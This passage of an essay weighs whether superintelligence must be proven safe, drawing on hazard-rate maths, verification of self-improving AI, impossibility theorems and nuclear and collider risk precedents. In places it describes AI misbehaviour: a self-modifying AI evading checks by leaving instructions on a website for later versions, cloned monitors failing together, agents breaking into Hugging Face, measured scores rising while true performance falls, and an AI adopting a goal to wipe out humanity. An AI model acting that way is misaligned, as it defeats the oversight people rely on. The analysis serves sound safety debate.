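|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 63% | Almost 100% | 100% |
| 1% divided by n | 5.1% | 9.3% | 100% |
| 1% divided by n² | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 1%, halving each year | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The second row shows that a falling hazard rate is not always enough. If the annual risk is 1% divided by the number of the year, it falls towards zero, but so slowly that a catastrophe is still certain eventually. However, the cumulative risk would not reach 50% for more than 10^29 years, long after the Sun has burned out.

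*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies the same mathematics to an AI that modifies itself. A separate program tests each proposed change and accepts it only if the evidence is strong enough. To keep the chance of ever accepting a bad change below 5%, the program can allow a 2.5% chance of error on the first test, 0.83% on the second, 0.42% on the third, and in general 5% divided by k(k + 1) on test k. These allowances never add up to more than 5%, and the limit holds even if the tests are not independent.

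The tests have to become stricter, but the amount of data required grows slowly. By one of their formulas, the millionth test would need only about four times as much data as the first to have a 90% chance of recognising an equally large improvement. However, a "bad change" here is one that fails to improve the AI's score on a chosen task. Researchers can measure that by running the AI on examples, but they can't measure the risk of human extinction through repeated trials.

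The comparison with perpetual motion is weakest here. Physicists can rule out every perpetual motion machine without looking at the design, because all of them would break the laws of thermodynamics. Nobody has found a similar law that keeps the risk from a computer program above some minimum. Yampolskiy has collected many results about what people cannot prove or predict about programs, but a program could be safe even if nobody could prove it.

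### Decisions that share a flaw

The figure of 63% in a day is also correct only if the decisions are independent, like rolls of a billion-sided die. But a single system makes all its decisions with the same goals and flaws.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the developers have accidentally built an AI that has the goal of getting rid of people and will do so on its first day. Otherwise, the AI never has that goal. The risk is 1% after a day and still 1% after a century, however many decisions the AI makes. Engineers reason the same way about aircraft software that either contains a dangerous fault or doesn't.

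Yampolskiy's figure of 99.9% could be the probability that each decision is safe, or how confident people are that the AI will never cause a catastrophe. In the first case, an AI that makes a billion independent decisions a second will probably cause a catastrophe within a microsecond. In the second, the total risk is 0.1%, however long the AI runs. The second meaning fits better, at least for an AI that doesn't change, because Yampolskiy was talking about how much confidence a proof can give.

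Shared flaws also weaken some safety measures. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Yampolskiy pointed out to The Great Simplification that they were "clones of each other". If a company has copies of a model watch one another for signs of rebellion, the copies could all fail together, as the emergency generators at Fukushima did.

### Why the risk might not fall

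Yampolskiy could accept all this mathematics and still ask why anyone should expect the hazard rate to fall. Modern commercial aviation has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, according to *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), but getting there took decades, and investigators learned a great deal from crashes. If the first AI catastrophe would kill everyone, researchers can learn only from near misses and from the failures of weaker systems, which may behave differently from stronger ones.

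Unlike an airliner, a superintelligence could also redesign itself while operating. Yampolskiy deliberately considered a system that keeps improving itself, which he took to be the worst case. Engineers can verify a fixed program once, but if a program rewrites its own code, they have verified only the old version. Yampolskiy told the Lex Fridman Podcast that such a system "can always cheat" by storing parts of its code elsewhere, for example by leaving instructions on a website for a later version to read. Each new version could introduce a new flaw, so being 99% sure that the first is safe doesn't make engineers 99% sure about later ones.

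In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) uses a model to show how the hazard rate could rise or fall. The model separates the danger of using an AI at its present level of ability from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both dangers. In Gan's main example, a year of it cuts the hazard rate at any given level of ability by about 64%.

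If developers stopped making AI more capable but continued this research at the same pace, the hazard rate would fall so quickly that the total hazard over all future time would equal only about 12 months at the starting rate. If they kept increasing capabilities at full speed, AI would become more dangerous faster than the research could make it safer. The chance of catastrophe within 18 months would be 75%, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard would come in the last three months of that period. Gan took these figures from a scenario or chose them for illustration, so they are not a forecast. But they show that steady progress in safety research does not guarantee a falling hazard rate if the AI's abilities grow quickly enough.

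Developers could try to keep the rate falling by checking every change an AI makes to itself and becoming stricter over time. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) found that a checker that judges changes by features shared by safe and unsafe changes must reject more and more good ones as it becomes stricter. In one example with a million proposed changes, where the checker is allowed one mistake on average, it can approve at most about 87 good ones. A checker that approves only what it can prove safe could approve about 500,000. Proof might therefore matter a great deal for a self-improving AI, but it would still depend on a specification of what "safe" means.

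A check can fail in other ways. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that an AI's measured score can rise with every accepted change while its true score falls. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves that one common kind of statistical guarantee about learning survives self-modification only if there is a limit on how complex the AI's models can become.

These results make Yampolskiy's pessimism more reasonable, but they don't show that the hazard rate cannot fall. They mostly describe what would have to be true for it to fall. They also suggest an alternative he gives little weight to, which is to build a superintelligence that cannot rewrite itself, or to stop it from doing so after a certain point. That would remove one of the main reasons for expecting the risk to stay high, though the risk from hackers and new situations would remain.

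### Ellen's perpetual learning machine

Remmelt Ellen also believes that nobody can keep a fully autonomous AI safe in the long run, and offers a version of the argument that doesn't depend on counting decisions. The essay *Designing for perpetual control* describes a "perpetual learning machine", which runs without human help and keeps changing itself in response to the world. A perpetual motion machine loses energy until it stops, whereas the learning machine would keep running but gradually lose the features that made it behave as its designers intended. If only a tiny fraction of the ways it could change are safe, Ellen asks, won't it eventually end up in an unsafe state?

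Engineers would presumably build in controls to correct this drift, but Ellen expects the controls to fail because of something like evolution. Parts of the machine that happen to survive and spread would become more common whether or not anyone wanted them to, and a control that held them back would be at a disadvantage. Unlike Yampolskiy's point about a billion decisions a second, this argument gives a reason why the hazard rate might stay the same or even rise.

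But the conclusion depends on how strong this selection is compared with the controls, and the essay doesn't estimate either. The tiny fraction of changes that are safe isn't enough to prove it. Most ways of rearranging an airliner's parts would make it crash, but mechanics don't rearrange them at random. Evolution isn't random either, so Ellen could be right, but someone would have to show that it creates dangers faster than the controls can correct them.

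Ellen acknowledges that no real machine will run for ever. The perpetual machine is an idealisation, like the perfectly efficient engine in physics textbooks, and the practical concern is what happens over hundreds of years. The shorter timescale makes the argument more relevant to people alive now, but it also means a catastrophe is no longer certain. Over 300 years, a constant risk of one in 10,000 a year adds up to about 3%. At one in 100 million a year, the looser of the limits Stuart Russell proposed, it adds up to about one in 300,000.

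### A limit on the total

A reader commenting on Ellen's essay pointed out that humanity is a perpetual learning machine too. People keep inventing more powerful technology, and every year there is some chance that they will destroy themselves with it. If that chance never shrinks fast enough, humanity is certain to go extinct eventually, with or without superintelligence. So the fact that a risk would become a certainty over unlimited time can't be enough reason to forbid something. The size of the risk and how soon it comes also matter.

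Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that nobody has ever created a safe human either, but that people are about equally powerful, so a group can restrain a dangerous individual. A superintelligence would be far more powerful than any group. That is a good reason to expect its hazard rate to be higher than a person's, but it doesn't show that the only acceptable rate is zero.

His argument does support a limit on the total risk over the whole time the superintelligence will run, including the risk from every later version of it. If it will run indefinitely, the hazard rate has to fall fast enough that the yearly risks add up to a small total. If people are certain to switch it off after 50 years, a low enough constant rate could be acceptable.

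This is a demanding version of the high-confidence standard. Suppose a government decides that the total risk may never exceed one in a million. A company shows that its superintelligence has a one in 100 million chance of causing a catastrophe in its first year. If it can show only that later years will be no riskier, it has justified running the system for at most about 100 years. If the system can rewrite itself and the company can't show anything about the next version's risk, the company hasn't justified even the first rewrite.

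## What the critics attack, and whether the objection defeats a demand for proof

Most critics of the demand take it to require proof or complete certainty, and their objection to that standard succeeds. They argue by naming something people already accept, such as an airliner or a radio transmitter, and pointing out that nobody could meet the standard for that either, though few of them use the phrase "proves too much". When these critics say what evidence they would accept, they usually describe something close to the high-confidence standard.

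### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was building a general AI system called OpenCog, published an early reply in 2010, in an essay carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The essay criticized the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which had once given him the title of director of research and later changed its name to MIRI. He thought its researchers and supporters believed in a "Scary Idea", that anyone who built an advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI" would very probably end the human race.

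Goertzel complained that people rarely explained what "provably" meant. His best guess was that it meant mathematical arguments would show the AI to be safe, given assumptions that some responsible party found reasonable. He suggested that this party might be "the overwhelming majority of scientists" or the institute itself. If scientists are the judges, this standard is close to the "broad scientific consensus" that the Statement on Superintelligence called for 15 years later. The standard falls short of certainty, because most scientists can find an assumption reasonable and still be wrong.

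Goertzel was answering a view that some of his readers had put to him. After he described OpenCog on his blog, several told him that creating an AGI without a proof of its friendliness was essentially the same as killing everyone. One wrote that anybody who went ahead without being "100% sure that it's safe" was "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel doubted that this reader had any direct connection with the institute. Its present leaders say on If Anyone Builds It that they do not demand a mathematical proof.

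He gave several reasons for doubting that anyone could supply the proof. A theorem about an ideal computer applies to a real one only if the accepted laws of physics hold, and physicists sometimes revise those laws. Nobody knows how to turn "friendliness" into a precise mathematical goal. No proof could rule out aliens who plan to eat humanity once it becomes intelligent enough. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system with a realistic amount of computing power must be partly unpredictable. He thought GOLEM, a design he had sketched, might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computing power to run.

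The first two reasons are versions of the gaps that engineers already find in proofs about ordinary software. The joke about aliens shows how much certainty would require. The last reason is the weakest, since it rests mainly on neuroscience and his own design work. An AI can also be unpredictable in most ways and still be guaranteed never to do one particular thing. For example, programmers can make sure that a good chess program makes only legal moves, even though nobody can predict every move.

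Goertzel wanted developers to gather evidence about safety by first building simple general AIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and studying their ethics as well as their abilities. Humanity could then use that evidence to decide what to do next, and he listed a pause in development as one of the options.

He also pointed out that not building AI has victims. If advanced AI could cure diseases, he wrote, then people who avoid creating it because of speculative fears are "killing my grandma". The comparison is as exaggerated as the one he was answering, but it raises a real problem for the proof standard, because nobody has proved that not building advanced AI is safe either.

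### Proving a negative

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep learning team, stated the objection in full in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. He wrote that trying to prove that AI can't cause human extinction is "akin to proving a negative", and that he also could not prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find humanity and wipe it out. Nobody thinks broadcasters should have waited for a proof about aliens, so Ng concluded that we learn very little from the lack of a proof about AI.

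The slogan that you can't prove a negative is false if taken literally. Mathematicians have proved that there is no largest prime number, and engineers can prove that a modelled water tank never overflows. But nobody can establish with certainty, from limited evidence, that something will never happen anywhere in the real world. This is enough for Ng's objection, because the proof standard requires exactly that certainty.

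Ng then did something more useful, which was to estimate the risk. He imagined one way in which AI might cause human extinction within a century and put a probability on each step:

1. One of the world's leading AI systems adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity (less than 1 in 1,000).
2. Other leading AI systems fail to notice it and stop it (less than 1 in 100).
3. It gains the ability to kill everyone (less than 1 in 100).

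Multiplying these gives 1 in 10 million. Ng offered this figure to illustrate the method, not as a definitive answer, and called for government agencies to do the calculation properly.

A risk of 1 in 10 million over a century is about 1 in a billion a year, which is the stricter end of the range that Stuart Russell proposed as an acceptable risk of extinction. If Ng's figures were right, and this were the only way AI could kill everyone, superintelligence would meet the strictest numerical standard that any leading advocate of a halt has suggested.

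The figures are very open to challenge, though. Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. If the other leading systems are copies of the rogue one or share its flaw, they are much less likely to raise the alarm, and an AI that has got past them may be much better at acquiring weapons. If the second and third probabilities were each one in two, the combined probability would be 1 in 4,000. But this is a disagreement about the size of the risk, and it doesn't require either side to demand a proof.

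### Ball and Tegmark

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, was one of the Statement's most prominent critics. He complained about the phrase "until proven safe", which does not appear in the Statement. In an exchange quoted by thezvi, he wrote that he would have stayed silent if the Statement had said only that people should never build superintelligence. He objected to the condition for lifting the ban, partly because he did not see how research could proceed under it.

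In late 2025 Ball debated Max Tegmark on the podcast Doom Debates, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* gives the full transcript. Tegmark opened by saying companies that sell medicines, cars or aircraft have to convince independent scientists that their product is "safe enough" and that its benefits outweigh its harms. He wanted the same for AI, so a company with a very powerful system might have to demonstrate that it could keep the system under control.

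Ball answered that "you can't prove a negative", and that the FAA does not require a manufacturer to prove its plane won't crash. It asks for affirmative statements about the plane's parts, for example that the metal in a turbine blade meets a technical standard. It also considers how the companies that make the parts manage risk and pass on information.

Tegmark said he agreed with everything Ball had said. The objection would have been a serious problem for him if he had been defending the proof standard, but he was asking companies to demonstrate a safety case. For aircraft, he said, the government wants to know the average number of flight hours before a failure and lets the manufacturer work out how to achieve it. He also said that the law requires a company that wants to build a nuclear reactor to calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. That figure allows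 some risk and is the same as the NRC's usual benchmark for core damage.

Later he said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, that developers make "a good quantitative case" before launching a system that it will not overthrow the US government. He did not ask for formal proof in the debate, though two years earlier he had called it the only path to controllable AGI.

Ball also accepted more than his slogan suggested. He said he would be willing to support using tests of a model if someone could specify them and "an acceptable threshold" for passing. He thought the leading companies would probably run such tests without a law. He also imagined a law under which the nine justices of the Supreme Court would vote in public on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, a judgment they could make without a proof. He wouldn't support such a law, but it would not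 worry him much, because he expected the justices to vote nine to nil that a takeover was unlikely.

Ball had already changed his mind on evidence of this kind. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill about catastrophic risks from AI, because he wasn't convinced that larger models would soon help people make biological weapons or carry out extreme cyberattacks. Then OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned through problems before answering and did much better at biology, mathematics and hacking. Ball raised his estimate of the risk and supported a narrower bill, SB 53, the following year. He did this without having, or asking for, proof that o1's successors would cause a pandemic.

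So by the end of the debate neither man was defending or attacking a demand for mathematical proof. They still disagreed about a great deal:

- **Timing.** Ball expected safety standards to develop over a decade or more, as companies gain experience and courts deal with harms. Tegmark wanted at least some of them in force before anyone builds a superintelligence.
- **Content.** Ball doubted that anyone could yet say what a company should affirm about a system that can do almost anything. He also feared that a regulator set up to prevent a takeover would end up blocking useful AI that threatened people's jobs.
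- **Burden of proof.** Tegmark put it on the companies. Ball said that anyone proposing a new system of prior approval has a high burden to meet too, and that nobody had met it for AI.
- **Size of the risk.** Asked about the next ten years without further regulation, Ball put the chance that AI takes over the world and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%. He later said he had made the number up on the spot. Tegmark put the chance of losing control above 90%.

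The host thought the last disagreement explained most of the others. It probably explains a lot, but the two men would still disagree if the threshold were strict enough. A risk of 0.01% over ten years is about 1 in 100,000 a year, which is 1,000 times the looser of Russell's limits. Someone who accepted both Ball's estimate and Russell's standard would have to oppose building superintelligence for now.

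In closing, Ball also fairly objected that Tegmark had spent little time defending the Statement itself. A rule that companies must make a safety case before launching a product is milder than a prohibition on developing it. Tegmark spoke sometimes of permission to build and sometimes of permission to launch. But he said he expected the rule to delay the development of superintelligence, perhaps for 20 years, because nobody could yet make a safety case for it.

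### An airliner, a vaccine and a new government

Against someone who really does hold the proof standard, such as Goertzel's reader or Roman Yampolskiy, the objection runs as follows:

1. Suppose that nobody should build or use anything until someone has proved, or is completely certain, that it will do no catastrophic harm.
2. Nobody has ever proved this, or been entitled to complete certainty about it, for an airliner, a vaccine or a new government.
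3. So nobody should have used any of them.
4. But people were right to use at least some of them, so the rule in line 1 is false.

The airliner is the easiest case. An aircraft that only just meets the FAA's limits has a small chance of killing everyone on board, so the FAA could never approve it under the rule in line 1.

A vaccine would fail a demand for proof of safety because trials are finite. Suppose 30,000 people receive a new vaccine in a trial and none die from it. If the true risk of death were 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no deaths would be 0.9999^30,000, or about 5%. The trial is good evidence that the risk is lower than that, but it can't show that the risk is zero. If 100 million people took the vaccine, a risk of 1 in 10,000 would kill 10,000 of them. A regulator can still be right to approve it if the disease is dangerous enough, and can keep monitoring for side effects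 afterwards.

US food law explicitly rejects the proof standard. The food additive regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations states that it is impossible at present to establish "with complete certainty the absolute harmlessness" of any substance. It defines "safe" as "a reasonable certainty in the minds of competent scientists" that the substance is not harmful when used as intended. This wording closely resembles the Statement's scientific condition. It also shows that a legal rule can require people to establish safety in advance without demanding proof.

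A new government is the comparator most like a superintelligence. It consists of intelligent agents who respond to attempts to control them, it can do an enormous variety of things, and it may try to weaken the courts and elections meant to restrain it. Some governments also control nuclear weapons. Nobody could write a mathematical model of a cabinet and its voters, let alone prove that the cabinet will never start a catastrophic war. If line 1 were true, no country could hold an election that might change its government.

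Keeping the old government would not satisfy the rule either, because nobody has proved that it is safe. Nor would withholding the vaccine, since nobody can be certain that an unvaccinated population will escape a catastrophic epidemic. When both options might end in catastrophe, a rule that requires certainty forbids both, although people have to choose one. A defender could limit the rule to new things, but the rule would then favour the old government even if that government were obviously more dangerous than its replacement.

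The comparisons are not equally strong. People accept new governments partly because they can usually vote them out or overthrow them, which might be impossible with a superintelligence. That is a good reason to be much more careful about a superintelligence, but it doesn't justify line 1, which would forbid electing a new government even if voters could easily reverse their choice.

### A theorem against perfect containment

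Some computer scientists argue that it is impossible in principle to prove a superintelligence safe. If they are right, requiring such a proof amounts to a permanent ban on superintelligence. The best-known version of this argument is *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), which tries to show that no program can reliably decide whether a superintelligence will harm people.

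Their argument starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will finish or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no checker can do this for every program. If one could, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. This program would run for ever if the checker predicted that it would finish, and stop if the checker predicted that it would run for ever. The checker would be wrong either way, so a perfect checker can't exist.

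*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares the checker to a library catalogue that states, for every book, whether it will have a sequel. One author announces that he will look up his own book and do the opposite of what the catalogue states.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend this from halting to harm. For any program that is sealed off so it can't affect the outside world, we can write a second program that runs the first one and, if it ever finishes, harms people. The second program is harmful exactly when the first one finishes. A perfect harm checker could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker can exist.

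A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 covers both cases. It concerns any yes-or-no question about what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written. Unless the answer is the same for every program, no checker can answer the question correctly for all of them. Two such questions are "Does it ever harm anyone?" and "Does it ever print the letter X?"

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program, with the state of the whole world as its input. They conclude that no method of containment can always work, and that the best anyone can hope for is an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) uses theorems by Turing and Kurt Gödel to make a similar argument that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably.

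Even if the argument worked, it would not refute the high-confidence standard, because the theorem allows an arbitrarily small error rate, such as one in a billion or one in a trillion.

Alfonseca and colleagues also write that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't set off a chain of events that ends in a nuclear war. People use their phones anyway, confident "for all practical purposes" that it won't. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but acknowledge that their theorem can't settle the matter. Yuan (2021) quotes Alfonseca making another comparison, about AI as intelligent as a person, in which he asks whether it is possible to control a human being in all circumstances. Few people think the impossibility of such control is a reason to stop having children.

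### Programs designed to be checked

Rice's theorem is about all programs at once, so it does not show that a proof of safety is impossible for every superintelligence. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge explained the difference in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is completely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

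A program that controls a floodgate could be written to search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is a whole number greater than 2, and to open the gate if it finds one. Until the 1990s nobody could have proved that the gate would stay shut. An engineer can prove it now because Andrew Wiles proved the theorem, although there is still no general method for settling such questions about programs. Even before Wiles's proof, an engineer who wanted a safe floodgate could have left out the search.

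A regulator would only need a checker that never approves a dangerous program, even if it couldn't classify every program correctly. The checker could return "safe" when it had a proof and "don't know" otherwise, and the regulator could refuse every program marked "don't know". Rice's theorem guarantees that this method will sometimes reject a harmless program, but that would inconvenience developers without endangering the public. Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's plan for chips that refuse to run code without a proof works this way.

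Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They wrote that formal verification works only for restricted kinds of programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. They thought a superintelligence could not be restricted in this way and still help with problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change.

CSER answered that an AI could be better than people at everything they do without running arbitrary programs. A person with a pencil and enough paper could also carry out the steps of any program, but people choose which calculations to do, and they do so for reasons. Engineers could build an AI that runs only the kinds of program they can analyse. This reply shows that Rice's theorem does not rule out a checkable superintelligence, but not that anyone can build one. CSER also cautions that complex programs may still have consequences that nobody can predict in practice.

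Melo and colleagues describe how developers might build such an AI. Developers would start with components they had proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof. They could make an unlimited number of different AIs this way. One of the designs adds a judge, a program that checks each output before it leaves the system. If the judge rejects an output, the system sends a harmless default answer instead. As long as the AI and the judge always finish running, the system is certain to send only outputs that the judge accepts.

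They acknowledge that a question can be answerable in principle but take far too long to answer. An AI that reads messages of 125 characters, or 1,000 bits, has about 10^301 possible inputs, so no one could test them all. The judge avoids this problem by checking only the outputs the AI actually produces.

The halting problem applies again to AI agents, because they call a model repeatedly until they judge a task complete, and so may never stop. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps. The counter would have to cover anything the agent starts elsewhere, such as a copy of itself on another computer.

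The largest difficulty is specifying what counts as harm, which other formal proofs about AI also face. Melo and colleagues leave this problem open, because they assume that somebody has already written a program that recognises harmful outputs. Computability theory adds very little to the difficulty.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard these problems can be with the "busy beaver", the simple computing machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping. No general method can identify the busy beaver for every size, but individual cases can still be solved. In 2021 the record holder among machines with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, but about 40 others might have run longer before stopping. In 2024 a group of volunteers published a computer-checked proof that none did, using arguments that worked for particular machines. However, the six-state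 record that Alfonseca and colleagues cite is more than 10^36,534 steps, so even a slightly larger machine can be vastly harder to analyse.

### Whether extinction justifies certainty

The best defence of the proof standard is that nobody would be left to learn from human extinction, whereas investigators can learn from a plane crash and make the next aircraft safer. Tegmark made this argument against Ball on The Cognitive Revolution. He said that learning from mistakes worked well for fire and cars, which people used for years before introducing fire codes and seat belts. But technology keeps getting more powerful, and eventually a single mistake is "one too many". He thought nuclear weapons had already passed that point, which is why the law bans people from buying hydrogen bombs rather than waiting to see whether anyone gets hurt.

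This is a strong argument for demanding evidence of safety before anyone builds a superintelligence, since people may have no chance to respond afterwards. It is also a strong argument for requiring a much lower probability of failure than people do for an airliner. Extinction would kill about 27 million times as many people as a crash that kills 300, without counting those who would otherwise have been born later.

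Even a limit 27 million times stricter than the one for airliners allows a probability above zero. Tegmark's own example supports this. Governments ban private hydrogen bombs and guard their own, but none is certain that its nuclear weapons will never go off by accident, and several have decided, rightly or wrongly, to live with the remaining risk. Arthur Compton, by his own account, also did not wait for proof that the first nuclear test could not ignite the atmosphere.

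A defender of the proof standard could drop the general rule and demand certainty only about extinction. The rule would then allow airliners, since no crash could kill everyone. But it would still forbid the phone app and the radio transmitter, because nobody can be completely certain that either will not lead to human extinction. Arguing that extinction is far worse than a crash would not exempt them, since the imagined nuclear war or alien attack might cause extinction too.

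The defender will say that these dangers are far-fetched, whereas the danger from superintelligence is real. That distinction is reasonable, but it is based on probability. Phones are exempt because the chance that one ends the world is small enough to ignore. If a superintelligence were shown to be no more likely than a phone to end the world, the defender would have no reason left to forbid it.

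Even if extinction were infinitely bad, so that no other benefit could justify the smallest chance of it, that alone would not justify demanding proof, because humanity might also die out without superintelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying out this century from pandemics and other causes, and that a superintelligence would halve that risk while adding a one in a million risk of its own. Building it would cut the total risk to about 1 in 2,000. Someone who cared only about avoiding extinction should then want to build it, but the proof standard would forbid it.

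The same comparison strongly favours waiting if it uses the estimates that advocates of a halt give. If superintelligence had a 10% chance of killing everyone, it would be 100 times as dangerous as all the other causes in the example combined. Waiting 20 years to make it safer would also usually be better than never building it, if the other risks stayed low in the meantime. Advocates can make this case with probabilities, without demanding certainty.

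A better argument for proof as a method is that developers might be unable to get the risk from a hostile superintelligence low enough without it. But even with a proof, there would be some chance that the model behind the proof was wrong. If developers got the total risk down to one in a trillion, a regulator who demanded certainty would still have to reject their system, just as it would reject one with a one in ten chance of killing everyone.

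## Whether the objection defeats a demand for high confidence

The original objection fails against anyone who demands only high confidence, because airliners and licensed medicines meet that standard. Whenever a regulator certifies a new airliner, the manufacturer has shown with high confidence that it is safe, and drug companies do the same for medicines through clinical trials. The objection's premise that nobody has shown airliners to be safe is therefore false by this standard.

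A new government is a harder case, because no one certifies that it is safe before it takes office, and some governments have started wars that killed millions of people. But voters only need to judge how much danger a new government adds compared with keeping the old one, and they usually have no reason to think it adds much. A government that planned to acquire nuclear weapons might add much more, but many people would want to stop it, so it isn't absurd for a standard to forbid that.

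But critics can repair the objection, most obviously by pointing out that airliners became this safe only after decades of flying and crashing less safe ones.

### The first jets

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said in an interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, that airliners became extremely safe through decades of fine tuning and careful engineering. Anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing a reliable one takes real expertise. LeCun thinks AI is in a similar position, since nobody yet has a good design for a superintelligence that engineers could make safe.

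A critic could turn the comparison into an argument against the demand:

1. Nobody should build a technology until there is well-supported confidence that its risk is below a stated level.
2. Before anyone had flown a jet airliner, nobody could have had that confidence about one.
3. So nobody should have built the first jet airliner.

LeCun didn't go this far. In response to Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that a superintelligence would escape control if its makers got it slightly wrong, he said it would be stupid to build the first transatlantic jet and send it across the ocean untested with a thousand people aboard, and that AI developers won't work that way either.

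Line 2 is true if it refers to the risk to passengers. The first commercial jet, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952, and three Comets soon broke up in mid-air. De Havilland then strengthened the cabin against metal fatigue (Nielsen 2026, *Which Future?*). Airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 over the last 50 years. In a note added to LeCun's interview, TIME's editors pointed out that this trial and error had killed thousands of passengers.

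But advocates of a halt want confidence that a different harm won't happen, namely that a superintelligence kills everyone or permanently takes control away from humanity. Engineers in 1952 had excellent reasons to be confident that the Comet wouldn't do that. At worst, a crash would kill the people on board and some on the ground, and others could investigate the cause. So if line 1 is about global catastrophe, the Comet met the standard before it flew.

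A fairer test is a technology that, as far as anyone knew at first, might have destroyed the world the first time someone used it. There have been very few, and in the best-known cases physicists calculated the risk before the first use.

### Setting fire to the atmosphere

During the Second World War, some physicists working on the atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the air. The explosion would make the surrounding air extremely hot. If nitrogen nuclei in the hot air fused and released enough energy to heat the next layer, the reaction could spread around the planet. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, as saying it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

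Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in a 1946 report. Fusing nuclei add energy to the hot air, but its electrons lose energy by giving off radiation, which mostly escapes because air is transparent to it. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Wherever the physics was uncertain, they assumed the more dangerous case, for example that nitrogen nuclei react every time they collide. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed at very high temperatures, but reaching those would have taken a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and a further effect would then have increased the losses.

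This is a strong argument, but its use at the time is less reassuring. The first test, Trinity, took place in July 1945, a year before the report came out, so the scientists must have relied on earlier versions of the calculation. Konopinski and his colleagues also admitted that their argument was complex, lacked a satisfactory experimental basis and needed further work.

Gwern's *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* reprints the mathematician Richard Hamming's account of checking the arithmetic for a physicist. Hamming found no mistakes, but realised he did not know whether the formulas for oxygen and nitrogen were right, since nobody could do experiments at such high energies. A friend told him not to worry, because "no one will ever blame you".

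Compton's figure is even less reliable. People often give it as one in three million, as Max Tegmark did when he named the Compton constant. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, traced it to a magazine interview in which Compton reportedly put the risk at three in a million, which is nine times higher. Compton said he would have stopped the test if the risk had been greater than three in a million.

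Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation could have produced Compton's number. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, told him through an intermediary that Compton had probably made it up and that it was "far, far too large". The scientists had good reason to be confident because they understood how hot air gains and loses energy, and Compton's number gave them no further reason.

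Later work supported their conclusion. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that a bomb could ignite the oceans only if they contained 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the bomb had a yield of about 20 million megatons.

### Colliders and cosmic rays

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) started up at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, some people feared that smashing particles together at close to the speed of light might destroy the Earth. The collisions might make a black hole that swallowed the planet. They might cause the vacuum of space to collapse into a different state, in which nothing we know could exist. Or they might make a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself.

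Brookhaven asked physicists to investigate. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, concluded that well-established physics "firmly excluded" all three. For a strangelet to be dangerous, for example, four things would have to be true:

1. Large amounts of strange matter are stable.
2. Very small lumps of it last long enough to do damage.
3. A collider can produce such lumps.
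4. The lumps have a negative charge, so they attract ordinary nuclei instead of repelling them.

Experts thought each of these unlikely.

The team also used evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been colliding with other matter for billions of years. About 10^47 natural collisions comparable to RHIC's have taken place in the part of the universe that could have affected us, and none has destroyed the vacuum. RHIC was going to produce only about 2 × 10^11. Cosmic rays have also caused about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei on the Moon, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter.

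CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, commissioned similar reviews for its more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) estimated that more than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least the LHC's energy had hit the Earth since it formed. Cosmic rays had therefore already produced the equivalent of the LHC's whole experimental programme about 100,000 times on Earth and about a billion times on the Sun.

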